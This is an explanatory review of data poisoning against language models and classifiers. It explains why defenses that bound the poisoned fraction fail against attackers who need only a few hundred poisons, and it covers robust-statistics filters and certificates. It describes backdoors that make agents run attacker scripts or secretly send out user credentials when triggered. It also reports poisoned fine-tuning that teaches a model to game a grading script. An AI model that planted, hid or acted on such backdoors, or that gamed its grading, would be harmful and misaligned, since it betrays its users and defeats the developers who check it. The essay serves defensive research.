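# Why data-poisoning defenses that assume a bounded poisoned fraction fail against attackers who need only a few poisons

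## Poison count, poisoned fraction and what a defense promises

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker places examples where the developer will collect them and train on them, without ever touching the finished model. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Exposure has grown considerably since then, because large language models learn from text that crawlers gather on the public web, where anyone can publish. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that ordinary security practice keeps strangers out of a system, whereas dataset creators "often invite the outside world in".

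Many defenses come with a mathematical guarantee, which usually assumes an upper limit on the share or number of malicious training examples. Some limit is necessary, because an attacker who wrote most of the data could teach the model nearly anything. But attackers can stay far below a generous limit and still succeed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple hidden behavior in language models of very different sizes. Those documents would be a tiny share of a modern training set, so a guarantee can fail to protect the model even when its assumption about the attacker is true.

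### Harming a whole model, or a few of its answers

How much data an attacker must poison depends partly on the attacker's goal. Some attackers want to make the model worse across the board, which NIST calls an availability attack. In an early example, the attacker filled messages labeled as spam with words from legitimate email, and the spam filter began to throw out legitimate email. These attacks are easy to notice because they lower accuracy, which developers measure. An attacker who simply flips labels may also need to poison a large percentage of the data.

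Other attackers want to change the model's behavior on a few inputs and leave the rest unchanged. In a targeted attack, they choose those inputs beforehand, for example one person's pronunciation of one digit in a speech recognizer. In a backdoor attack, they choose a trigger, a phrase or pattern they can add to inputs later, and the model learns during training to misbehave whenever the trigger appears. The standard illustration, which Goldblum and colleagues reproduce, is an image classifier that recognizes ordinary stop signs but classifies a stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. The usual measure of a backdoor attack is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

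A backdoor can leave the rest of a model's behavior almost unchanged. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining text and taught the models to download and run a script from the attacker's address when a request contained a file path with the word "anthropic". The later training stages used only clean data. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests that contained such a path. On ordinary command-line requests, the rate was 0.0%. On general benchmarks taken after pretraining, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one.

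A developer who tests on clean inputs learns nothing about the backdoor, because the trigger is too rare in them to noticeably affect average error. If the trigger appears in one ordinary input out of a million, a backdoor that works every time adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the model's average error. That increase is too small to measure on any realistic test set, and a theorem about average error can hold despite the backdoor.

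### Two ways to limit the attacker

The training-set size, N, is the number of examples or documents a model trains on. The poison count, k, is the number of those that the attacker inserts or alters, and the poisoned fraction is ε = k/N. Researchers who work on language models sometimes count tokens, the word pieces a model reads, instead of documents. The 0.1% in the agent experiment is a share of tokens. A fixed-count attacker keeps k the same as N grows.

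The older assumption bounds the poisoned fraction and comes from robust statistics, which since the 1960s has studied how to estimate things from partly corrupted data. In the model named after Peter Huber, each data point comes with probability 1−ε from the distribution the analyst cares about, and with probability ε from a distribution the adversary chooses. This adversary can only add points, and picks them without seeing the good ones. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a stronger adversary, who inspects the whole sample, removes up to a fraction ε of it and replaces the removed points with arbitrary ones. Papers also define the fraction slightly differently. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) counts added poisons as a fraction of the clean data, so "30% poisoned" there means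 30 poisons for every 100 clean examples, or about 23% of the final set.

The other assumption bounds the poison count. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) measure an attack by the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn the clean training set into the poisoned one. This distance does not depend on N. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so inserting 250 new documents gives a distance of 250, while rewriting 250 existing documents gives a distance of 500.

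For a fixed-count attacker the two assumptions come apart as data grows. Take k = 250 and a defense that assumes ε is at most 1%:

| Training-set size N | Poisoned fraction ε when k = 250 | Poisons a 1% bound would allow | Does the assumption hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 50 | No |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 500 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 10,000 | Yes |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00025% | 1,000,000 | Yes |

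The assumption holds from N = 25,000 onward, with a wider margin at each larger N. With 100 million documents, the attacker uses one four-thousandth of the poisons the defense is claimed to withstand. A successful attack in the lower rows therefore cannot be explained by the attacker exceeding the bound.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) reports a real case like those in the upper rows. In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels, 250 corrupted images could make a classifier get more than 90% of triggered test images wrong. Those 250 are 0.5% of the whole training set but equal to 5% of the images under one label. An assumption that at most 1% of the data is poisoned therefore holds if the defender counts over the whole set, but fails if the defender counts label by label. The poisons are also easier to notice when the defender inspects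 one label at a time.

Until recently, most experimenters also measured poison as a fraction of the training data. Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on poisoning pretraining data assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, which for a large model means an implausible amount of malicious text. The AI developer Anthropic, a partner in that study, called this assumption unrealistic for the same reason, though it limited its own finding to simple, low-stakes backdoors. Using percentages made large models look safer than they are, because the amount of poison an attacker needed seemed to grow with the dataset.

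A bound on the number of poisons does not depend on the size of the training set. If a guarantee covers nine changes and the attacker makes 250, the attacker has exceeded the bound whether the training set has 5,000 examples or 100 million. In that case, we need to explain why the defender did not choose a larger bound.

### What the defender gets in return

A robust estimator is a method for computing a summary of the data, such as an average, that stays close to the truth when a fraction ε of the points is arbitrary. If one value of a million is added to 99 values of 10, the plain average jumps to about 10,010, while the median stays at 10. In data with thousands of dimensions, the obvious generalizations of the median do badly, and much of the modern work that Diakonikolas and Kane survey went into finding efficient methods whose error depends on ε and not on the number of dimensions.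 If ε stays constant, some error remains however much data is collected, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" for that reason. A fixed-count attacker is easier to handle in this respect, because ε shrinks as N grows and the unavoidable error shrinks with it. But the guarantee covers only a summary of the whole distribution, so it can improve with N while 250 documents still plant a backdoor.

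Outlier removal relies instead on poisons looking different from clean examples. The defender scores every training example for abnormality, deletes the highest scorers and trains on the rest. Steinhardt and colleagues analyze a simple filter that measures how far each example lies from the center of its class. Other filters examine a trained network's internal representation of each example, where a trigger can be much easier to detect than in the raw image or text. On their poisoned image sets, Tran, Li and Madry often removed every corrupted example, and after retraining, triggered images fooled the classifier hardly more often than they fooled one trained on clean data. These experimental results apply to particular attacks, however. Proving a guarantee for a filter requires further assumptions, and Steinhardt and colleagues prove an approximate upper bound on average test error.

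A certificate proves that the model's answer on a given input cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples change. The largest number for which the proof holds is the certified radius of that prediction. The defender can compute it from the training set they have, including any poisons. Every training set within the radius leads to the same answer, so if the attacker made no more changes than that, the unknown clean set is among them and would have given the same answer. The guarantee doesn't require the data to follow any distribution, and it holds even if the input contains a trigger. Levine and Feizi call such guarantees pointwise, in contrast to "distributional" guarantees about average accuracy. They add that Steinhardt and colleagues had used "certified" in the distributional sense, so readers need to check which sense is meant. Neither kind of guarantee proves that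 an answer is correct, because a model trained on clean data can also make mistakes, and those wrong answers can be certified.

### How a defense fails with its assumption intact

A defense's guarantee can hold without covering the behavior under attack. Steinhardt and colleagues study attackers who want to raise overall test loss, and set aside attacks on individual examples or small groups. On the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, they show that an idealized filter keeps the error below about 7% even after the attacker adds 30% poisoned data. A classifier could meet this strong bound and still get every digit with a backdoor trigger wrong, provided triggers are rare among ordinary digits. Goldblum and colleagues wrote in 2020 that outlier methods from robust statistics stop an adversary from significantly changing a model "by just injecting a few inputs". That is a fair reading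 of the theorems for average behavior, but not for backdoors. The guarantee they describe concerns any single data point with a large effect on the model, whereas 250 documents that teach the same behavior can each have a small effect.

Filters can also fail to find poisons when they are rare. NIST observes that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it, and less well against stealthy attacks. Consider a filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean examples. With 250 poisons among 5,000 examples, it discards about 48 clean ones. With 250 among 100 million, it discards about a million, or 4,000 for each poison, and making it less aggressive means missing more poisons. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on filtering with the help of verified examples, also reports that filters relying on statistics alone tend to discard large volumes of clean data to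 catch the poisons. A defender might instead compare the data with a small set of examples believed to be clean, but *SAGE* reports that five representative defenses of this type collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters against small poison budgets need to catch nearly everything. Their most effective poisons were also written as ordinary technical prose, with no conversation format for a filter to search for.

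Finally, a defense can be sound and cover triggered inputs, yet reduce accuracy so much that a developer declines to use it. Levine and Feizi's method trains many separate models on disjoint parts of the data and takes a vote. One inserted document can therefore affect only one model's vote, but each model learns from a small part of the data. On CIFAR-10, the method certified at least half of the test images against no more than nine insertions or deletions, far fewer than 250. Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can influence the model, so by definition it gives some resistance to poisoning, but NIST warns that the resulting models may be less accurate.

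## Controlled experiments: how many poisons an attack needs as data grows

To learn whether an attack depends on the poison count k or the poisoned fraction ε, an experimenter has to change one without changing the other. The simplest way is to hold k fixed and enlarge the training set with clean data. If the attack depends on ε, it should weaken as the training set grows.

### From 6 billion to 260 billion tokens

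Souly and colleagues did this in what were then the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called compute-optimal because it makes good use of a fixed computing budget, so larger models got more data, as they do in practice. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

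The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Researchers can measure this behavior during pretraining, but they can't yet detect a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because the model hasn't learned to refuse. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so random tokens score very high. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant noticeably degraded text.

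With 100 poisons the attack failed at every model size. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the compute-optimal dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the one for the largest. The fraction fell by a factor of more than 20, but the outcome hardly changed. Halfway through training, every model had seen about half of its poisons, whatever the size of its dataset, and the backdoors took hold at similar stages.

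However, this comparison changes the model size and the amount of clean data at once. Extra clean data might weaken a backdoor while a larger model, which tends to learn more from each example, strengthens it, and the two effects could cancel. The runs with half and double the data help rule this out because they vary the amount of clean data fourfold while keeping the model size fixed, and the attack again worked about equally well. Fourfold is a narrow range, so the smaller experiments described next are stronger evidence that the amount of clean data matters little in itself. The distinction makes little difference to an attacker, because developers usually enlarge the model and the dataset together.

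### Varying the rate with the model held fixed

Pythia is a family of open-source language models whose developers published checkpoints from the middle of training so that other researchers could resume from them. Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (a batch is the group of examples a model processes before each weight update) and how often poisoned batches appeared. Overall, between 0.1% and 5% of the data was poisoned.

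The runs' attack success rates roughly overlapped when plotted against the number of poisons each model had seen so far. Runs with a low poisoning rate had gone through much more clean data by the time they reached a given number of poisons, but this made little difference. Another experiment used checkpoints from early, halfway through and near the end of Pythia's original training, the last of which had seen four times as much clean data as the first. All three checkpoints showed the backdoor strongly after training at the same learning rate on four batches made up entirely of poisons.

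Those four batches held about 4,100 poisons, far more than 250, which suggests that a model needs more poisons when they are packed together. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of weight updates involving poison matters as well as the number of poisons, since a batch full of poisons still produces only one update. If they are right, an attacker with a few poisoned documents scattered through a huge dataset already has an advantage, because nearly every one of them falls in a separate update.

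Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data over a much wider range in their experiments on fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The attacker poisons the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it complies when the trigger is present. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. For a given number of poisons, the success rate barely changed as the clean data grew. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. For the switch to German, success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisons at all three dataset sizes. That is 5% to 9% of a set of 1,000 examples, and 0.05% to 0.09% of a set of 100,000.

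They then searched for formulas that fit these results. For the Llama runs, with k poisons among N examples, they obtained

attack success rate = 0.86 × N^(−0.86^k)

As k grows, 0.86^k shrinks toward zero, and the dataset size stops affecting the result. For an 80% success rate, the formula gives about 30 poisons when N is 1,000 and about 34 when N is 100,000. In general, the required count grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of N, which is slow enough to call near-constant. The formula for the Pythia runs doesn't contain N at all. But Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, and that small changes in the data could lead to a different one. Public pretraining datasets run to trillions of tokens, so a curve fitted to at most 100,000 fine-tuning examples is poor evidence about them.

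The required count is also constant only for a given training procedure. On GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, the number of poisons needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate sixteenfold. This is a larger change than they saw from using a hundred times as much data.

A separate team found the same pattern in classifiers that screen a chatbot's conversations for harmful content. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) poisoned the classifiers' training data, and a small, constant number of poisons was enough to install a backdoor regardless of the size of the training set. Under some conditions the backdoor also made the classifier less robust, which could give the attack away.

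### What happens when the poisons stop

Clean data had little effect when it was mixed in with the poisons, but it did more when it came afterward. Souly and colleagues took Pythia models with an attack success rate near 100% and trained them on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate declined slowly. In one run it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took longer than the one before. Backdoors that started out equally strong faded at different speeds depending on how the team had arranged the poisons. The team did not offer an explanation because they had only three arrangements to compare.

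The effect was stronger in fine-tuning. When all the poisons came at the beginning, later clean training brought the attack's success rate close to zero by about 100,000 examples. Poisons at the very end worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate had not already tapered off. Random mixing worked best for the attacker, and it is also the most realistic arrangement for documents collected by a web crawler. Poisons then keep appearing until the end of pretraining, so there is no long stretch of clean training until post-training begins.

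Training directly against the planted behavior worked much faster. For the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and somewhat longer training cut it nearly to zero in Pythia. The examples didn't contain the trigger, so a defender wouldn't need to know it, but they would need to know what the backdoor does. Safety training routinely addresses compliance with harmful requests, but it can't cover behavior that nobody has thought of.

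Souly and colleagues left two important questions open: whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, and whether complicated behaviors take more poisons than simple ones. They also didn't test any filters on the training data, so their counts apply to ordinary training without defenses. The number of poisons that a learner designed to resist them could tolerate is a separate, theoretical question.

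### A behavior that takes hundreds more

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate backdoor. The attacker publishes a fine-tuned model for others to download and use as an agent that runs shell commands. Once the date in the model's instructions reaches 2026, the model issues an extra command that sends the user's credentials to the attacker, while its reply mentions only the work the user asked for. With 3,181 poisoned conversations and as many clean ones, the backdoor fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

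To find out how much poison this takes, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations met that threshold, even when nearly half of the training data was poisoned. Installation was common with about 1,000 or more.

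Pallakonda and colleagues add that installation shows no steady trend when they sort the runs by fraction instead. That argument is weaker, as their own figures show:

| Poisoned fraction | Runs in which the backdoor installed |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

Installation rises with the fraction, apart from one dip in the middle that could easily be chance. This is expected, because runs with high fractions also tended to have high counts. The better evidence is that no run with fewer than 750 poisons succeeded. The experiment varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, and runs with more clean data trained for more steps. The results are therefore more informative about small counts at high fractions than about what 1,000 poisons would do among a million examples.

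The threshold isn't sharp either. With 2,000 poisons and 2,386 clean conversations, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data, were almost identical, so a developer could not have told from the loss which models had a working backdoor.

The harder behavior probably explains part of the gap between 50 or 90 poisons and 750. The model has to compose an extra command and combine it with the legitimate one, and it has to react to a date, which appears in every conversation, rather than to an odd phrase that appears nowhere else. But the two teams also used different models and training settings, and the learning rate alone can change the count severalfold. No experiment has yet planted simple and complicated behaviors under otherwise identical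 conditions.

### Agents poisoned during pretraining

Hu and colleagues' experiment on command-line agents addresses both questions that Souly and colleagues left open. They trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, so the count and fraction of poison were the same for every model. The attack's success rate still rose steeply with model size. With the file-path trigger, it was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. This supports the idea that larger models need less poison, and that their greater susceptibility could offset any weakening of the attack from the extra clean data they train on.

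These percentages use Pass@32, which counts an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries. This measure favors the attacker, since an agent that misbehaves on only 7% of independent tries at a request will misbehave at least once in 32 tries about 90% of the time. Hu and colleagues argue that it is the right measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger repeatedly and the attacker needs it to work only once. On a single try, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command 50.9% of the time and the smallest model 0.7%.

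The backdoor also survived post-training. Hu and colleagues put the models through three clean stages: fine-tuning on example conversations, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. At 4 billion parameters, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Before the first stage, it was much lower and varied widely between seeds, because the models hadn't yet been trained on the conversation format of the test requests. A check right after pretraining could therefore have missed the backdoor. None of the clean data specifically contradicted the planted association, unlike the English answers to German questions that Souly and colleagues used.

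Comparing these results with the 250 documents of the gibberish experiment requires converting percentages to document counts. Hu and colleagues state that 2,500 of their documents made up 0.0005% of the 100 billion tokens. At the same average length, 0.1% would be about 500,000 documents. They also tried smaller amounts, mostly with a second trigger, a nonsense string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The table gives success in 32 tries at the end of post-training.

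| Poisoned documents | Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned fraction | Trigger | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.1% | file path | 92.7% |
| about 500,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.1% | nonsense string | 10.5% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | nonsense string | 0.8% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | nonsense string | 20.8% |
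| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | nonsense string | 0.6% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.0005% | nonsense string | 1.4% |
| 250 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.00005% | file path | 0.0% |

The first two rows are averages over three seeds, and the rest are single runs. Four more runs with 250 documents, on the two smaller models, also ended at 0.0%. The reliable production of gibberish with 250 documents is therefore weak evidence of how many documents other behaviors need. Document length explains some of the difference, since these documents averaged about 200 tokens and those in the gibberish experiment 1,680. But 2,500 of the short documents contain slightly more text than 250 of the long ones, and they produced the malicious command on only 1.4% of requests. The rate per attempt was 0.07%, or roughly 22 of 32,000. Without the trigger it was zero, so the backdoor was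 real but extremely weak.

The three rows with 50,000 documents are the closest to a fixed-count test of this behavior, since the model and its dataset grow together. Success went from 0.6% to 20.8%, then fell to 0.8%. Random variation could explain much of that, because even with 500,000 documents and the nonsense string, the three seeds at 4 billion parameters ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. These runs therefore don't settle whether agent backdoors need a constant number of poisoned documents. The strongest result came from an attack that held the fraction fixed at 0.1%, and nobody has shown it with a few hundred documents.

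The content of the documents mattered at least as much as their number. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison that made up the same share of the data. With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time when the documents described the planted association as a fact, but only 3.2% of the time when they imitated conversations. Any measured threshold therefore depends on how well the attacker designed the documents, and better ones could lower it.

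### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In the experiments so far, adding clean data has at most weakened an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, describe cases in which an attack works only once someone adds clean data. They call this homeopathic learning.

The first experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that one model can pick up traits from another through data that seems unrelated to them. A "teacher" model instructed to answer in German writes lists of numbers for a user named Michael. Without the instruction, the same model writes lists for users with other names. A "student" model fine-tuned on a few thousand of Michael's lists still answers in English. A second student, fine-tuned on the same lists plus the other users' lists, answers in German when a prompt contains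 the name Michael and in English otherwise. Only the second student has a backdoor, even though the number of poisons is the same for both and they make up a smaller fraction of the second student's data.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose a model's tendency to speak German is

a × task + b × trigger

where "task" is 1 if the prompt asks for a list of numbers and "trigger" is 1 if it contains the name. Both are 1 in every poisoned example, so the poisons determine only the sum a + b. Many combinations of a and b fit equally well, and regularization, the pressure in training toward small weights, favors giving the credit to the task. When Michael later asks an ordinary question, "task" is 0 and b is close to zero, so the answer comes in English. The clean lists change this. They involve the same task without the name and without any German influence,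 which pushes a toward zero. To fit the poisons, b then has to be large, and the name works as a trigger on any question.

A second experiment, more relevant to safety, used poisoned examples of a model cheating on programming tasks under an instruction that its only goal is to pass the grading script. After training on these alone, the model gave misaligned responses 7% of the time, about as often as before training. Clarke and colleagues then added clean examples with a normal instruction until only 20% of the data was poisoned. The rate rose to 16% under the grading-script instruction but did not change under a normal one. They found similar effects with a dataset of archaic bird names and in a classifier of handwritten digits.

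These results come from small models and fine-tuning datasets built for the purpose. The clean examples also have to resemble the poisons but lack the trigger, and most text on the web doesn't resemble any particular poison. These results don't establish that backdoors generally get stronger as pretraining data grows, and Souly and colleagues saw no such increase.

However, the same explanation fits one of the *SilentCall* results. Most of the installed backdoors also fired without the trigger when poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones. Only 7 of the 27 backdoored models in that group fired on 2% or less of ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 where clean conversations were at least as numerous. The typical backdoored model leaked credentials on 94% of ordinary requests with 795 clean conversations, and on 0.3% with 3,181. The clean conversations showed the same kind of work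 without the theft, which taught the model to wait for the date. This made the backdoor harder to find, because a model that leaks constantly is easy to catch.

Souly and colleagues had built a similar contrast into their Llama experiments by including, for every poison, a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Developers have good reasons to add such refusals, but the refusals may also help a backdoor stay hidden. Clarke and colleagues also warn anyone who audits data in separate batches that a batch that has no effect when a model trains on it alone can still plant a backdoor when combined with the rest of the training set.

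## Theorems that assume a bounded fraction: robust statistics

The models in these experiments were trained without any defense. Robust statistics offers defenses with proven limits on error, and if the attacker adds a fixed number of poisons, those limits tighten as the developer adds clean data. But they apply to average error, which a backdoor barely affects.

### The breakdown point

Huber proposed his model of contaminated data in 1964. A common way to compare estimators on such data is by their breakdown point, which *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) informally describes as the fraction of observations an adversary would need to control to corrupt the estimate completely. The mean of N observations has a breakdown point of 1/N, because a single extreme value is enough, while the median has a breakdown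 point of one half.

When the poisoned fraction is below the median's breakdown point, an attacker can still move the median, but only by a limited amount. Suppose the clean data follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the attacker adds 250 enormous values. If there are 1,000 observations in total, the median moves to the point with two-thirds of the clean values below it, which is about 0.43σ from the true center. If there are 100 million, it moves by about 0.000003σ.

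### Estimating an average in many dimensions

This protection is harder to get in the high-dimensional data that machine learning uses. In a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction, a typical point lies about √d from the center, so a defender can't discard points merely for being that far out. An attacker can therefore place all the poisons at that distance in the same direction, which moves the mean by ε√d. With 1% poison and 10,000 dimensions, that is one standard deviation. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that taking the median of each coordinate separately can give an error of similar size. John Tukey's generalization of the median avoids this problem, but computing it is intractable in general.

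The 2016 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithms whose error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, for Gaussians and a few other families of distributions. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) proved a result under a much weaker assumption about the clean data, that its variance is at most σ² in every direction (a covariance of at most σ²I). Given enough data, the algorithm's estimate of the mean lies within a constant multiple of σ√ε of the true mean, with probability 9/10.

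No method can improve on σ√ε by more than a constant factor. Clean data could have a fraction ε of its points at distance σ/√ε from all the others. These points contribute about ε × σ²/ε = σ² to the variance, so the assumption permits them, and they shift the mean by ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. But an attacker could have inserted the same points. The defender sees the same data either way, so they can't know which mean is right.

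The algorithm that achieves this bound is a filter:

1. Compute the mean of the data and the variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction in which the variance is largest.
3. If that variance is at most a small multiple of σ² (nine, in the 2017 paper), stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. Draw a cutoff at random between zero and the highest score, and delete every point above it.
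5. Go back to step 1 with the remaining points.

The random cutoff makes a point's chance of deletion proportional to its score. When the variance is too large, poisons account for most of the total score, so on average each round deletes more poisons than clean points.

Diakonikolas and Kane explain why checking the variance works. Suppose that 1% of the points are poisons and that they pull the mean by 0.5σ. They must lie 50σ away on average in the direction of the pull, which adds at least 0.01 × 50² = 25 times σ² to the variance, enough to trigger the filter. If they pull the mean by only 0.1σ, they can lie 10σ away and add just σ², which the filter may tolerate. With ε = 0.01, a pull of 0.1σ equals σ√ε, the error the theorem already permits. So the filter only has to find what Diakonikolas and Kane call "consequential outliers", those that noticeably move the estimate.

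For a fixed-count attacker, ε = k/N, and the contamination term in the error becomes σ√(k/N). The table leaves out the constant factor and takes k = 250:

| Training-set size N | Contamination term σ√ε | Distance at which 250 poisons add σ² to the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.22σ | 4.5σ |
| 50,000 | 0.071σ | 14σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016σ | 63σ |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0016σ | 632σ |

The middle column shows that the guarantee gets stronger as the dataset grows, and the last column shows how little the filter then has to remove. Among 100 million examples, 250 poisons could all lie 100σ from the mean in the same direction and add only 2.5% of σ² to the variance. The filter could stop at step 3 with every poison still in the data, and its estimate of the mean would be very accurate.

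The theorem also requires about (d/ε) log d examples. When ε = k/N, the N cancels and k must be at least about d log d, which 250 poisons satisfy only in about 60 dimensions or fewer. In more dimensions, a defender can assume a larger fraction than the true one, because the theorem also covers attackers who poison less than the assumed fraction. The error is then about σ√(d log d/N), again leaving out constants. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 million examples, that is 0.03σ, while even the plain mean of unpoisoned data would be off by about 0.01σ. The error still shrinks as N grows, but most of it comes from the difficulty of estimating 10,000 numbers at once.

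### From averages to trained models

Training a model depends on an average, although the model's parameters aren't themselves an average of the training data. Each example has a gradient, which describes how adjusting each parameter slightly would change the model's loss on that example. Training adjusts the parameters until the average gradient is close to zero, and poisons affect the result by shifting this average.

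*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses this to protect many kinds of models. The algorithm trains a model as usual and computes the gradient of every training example at the final parameters. It then filters the gradients as above, looking for a direction in which they vary too much and deleting examples that lie far out along it. It retrains on the remaining examples and repeats the process until the filter deletes nothing.

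The theorem assumes that the clean gradients have variance of at most σ² in every direction, whatever the parameters, and that there are enough examples. With probability at least 9/10, the algorithm then ends near a critical point of the average loss on clean data, meaning that no small change to the parameters would reduce this loss faster than at a rate of about σ√ε. (The bound also includes a term for the imprecision of the training procedure itself.)

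The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is convex, the trained model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most about rσ√ε, where r is the radius of the region of allowed parameters. If the loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least ξ in every direction, the excess is at most about εσ²/ξ. Against an attacker with a fixed number of poisons, these bounds shrink like 1/√N and 1/N. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the theorem guarantees only a near-critical point, which may be a poor solution.

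In experiments, Sever did well against attackers with a sizable share of the data. On a spam dataset with 1% corrupted examples, Diakonikolas and colleagues measured a test error of 7.4% with Sever, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% with other filters and 3% without corruption.

Steinhardt and colleagues had earlier derived their bound for a simpler filter, which keeps only the examples in a permitted region around the center of each class. After any attack, the average test loss is at most approximately

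the minimum, over all models, of (average loss on clean data + ε × largest loss on any permitted point)

With enough data, test loss is close to the loss on the clean training examples. Losses are never negative, so the clean loss is at most the total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. Training minimizes that total, so the trained model's total is no higher than any other model's. Against a model fixed in advance, the attacker raises the total most by putting every poison at the one permitted point where that model's loss is highest. This argument also assumes that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter.

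If the largest permitted loss is 10, poisons equal to 3% of the clean data add 0.3 to the bound, while 250 poisons among 100 million examples add 0.000025. By this measure, an attacker who adds a fixed number of poisons is again harmless when the dataset is large.

Attackers with larger shares can still do serious damage. The 7% error bound for handwritten ones and sevens assumes a filter that knows the true center of each class. When Steinhardt and colleagues let the filter estimate the centers from the poisoned data, an attacker with 30% poison raised the error to 40%. On movie reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even though the filter knew the true centers. The attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later evaded several common filters and raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%, also with 3%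 poison. All of these attacks need a constant share of the data, and an attacker with 250 poisons can reach 3% only if the dataset has about 8,300 examples or fewer.

### What a small average error leaves open

Let p be the probability that an ordinary, unpoisoned input contains the trigger. A model's average error is then

p × (error on triggered inputs) + (1 − p) × (error on all other inputs)

The second term can't be negative, so if a theorem limits the average error to r, the error on triggered inputs is at most r/p. This assumes a perfect classifier exists. Otherwise, r is the excess error over the best possible classifier, and r/p limits the excess error on triggered inputs.

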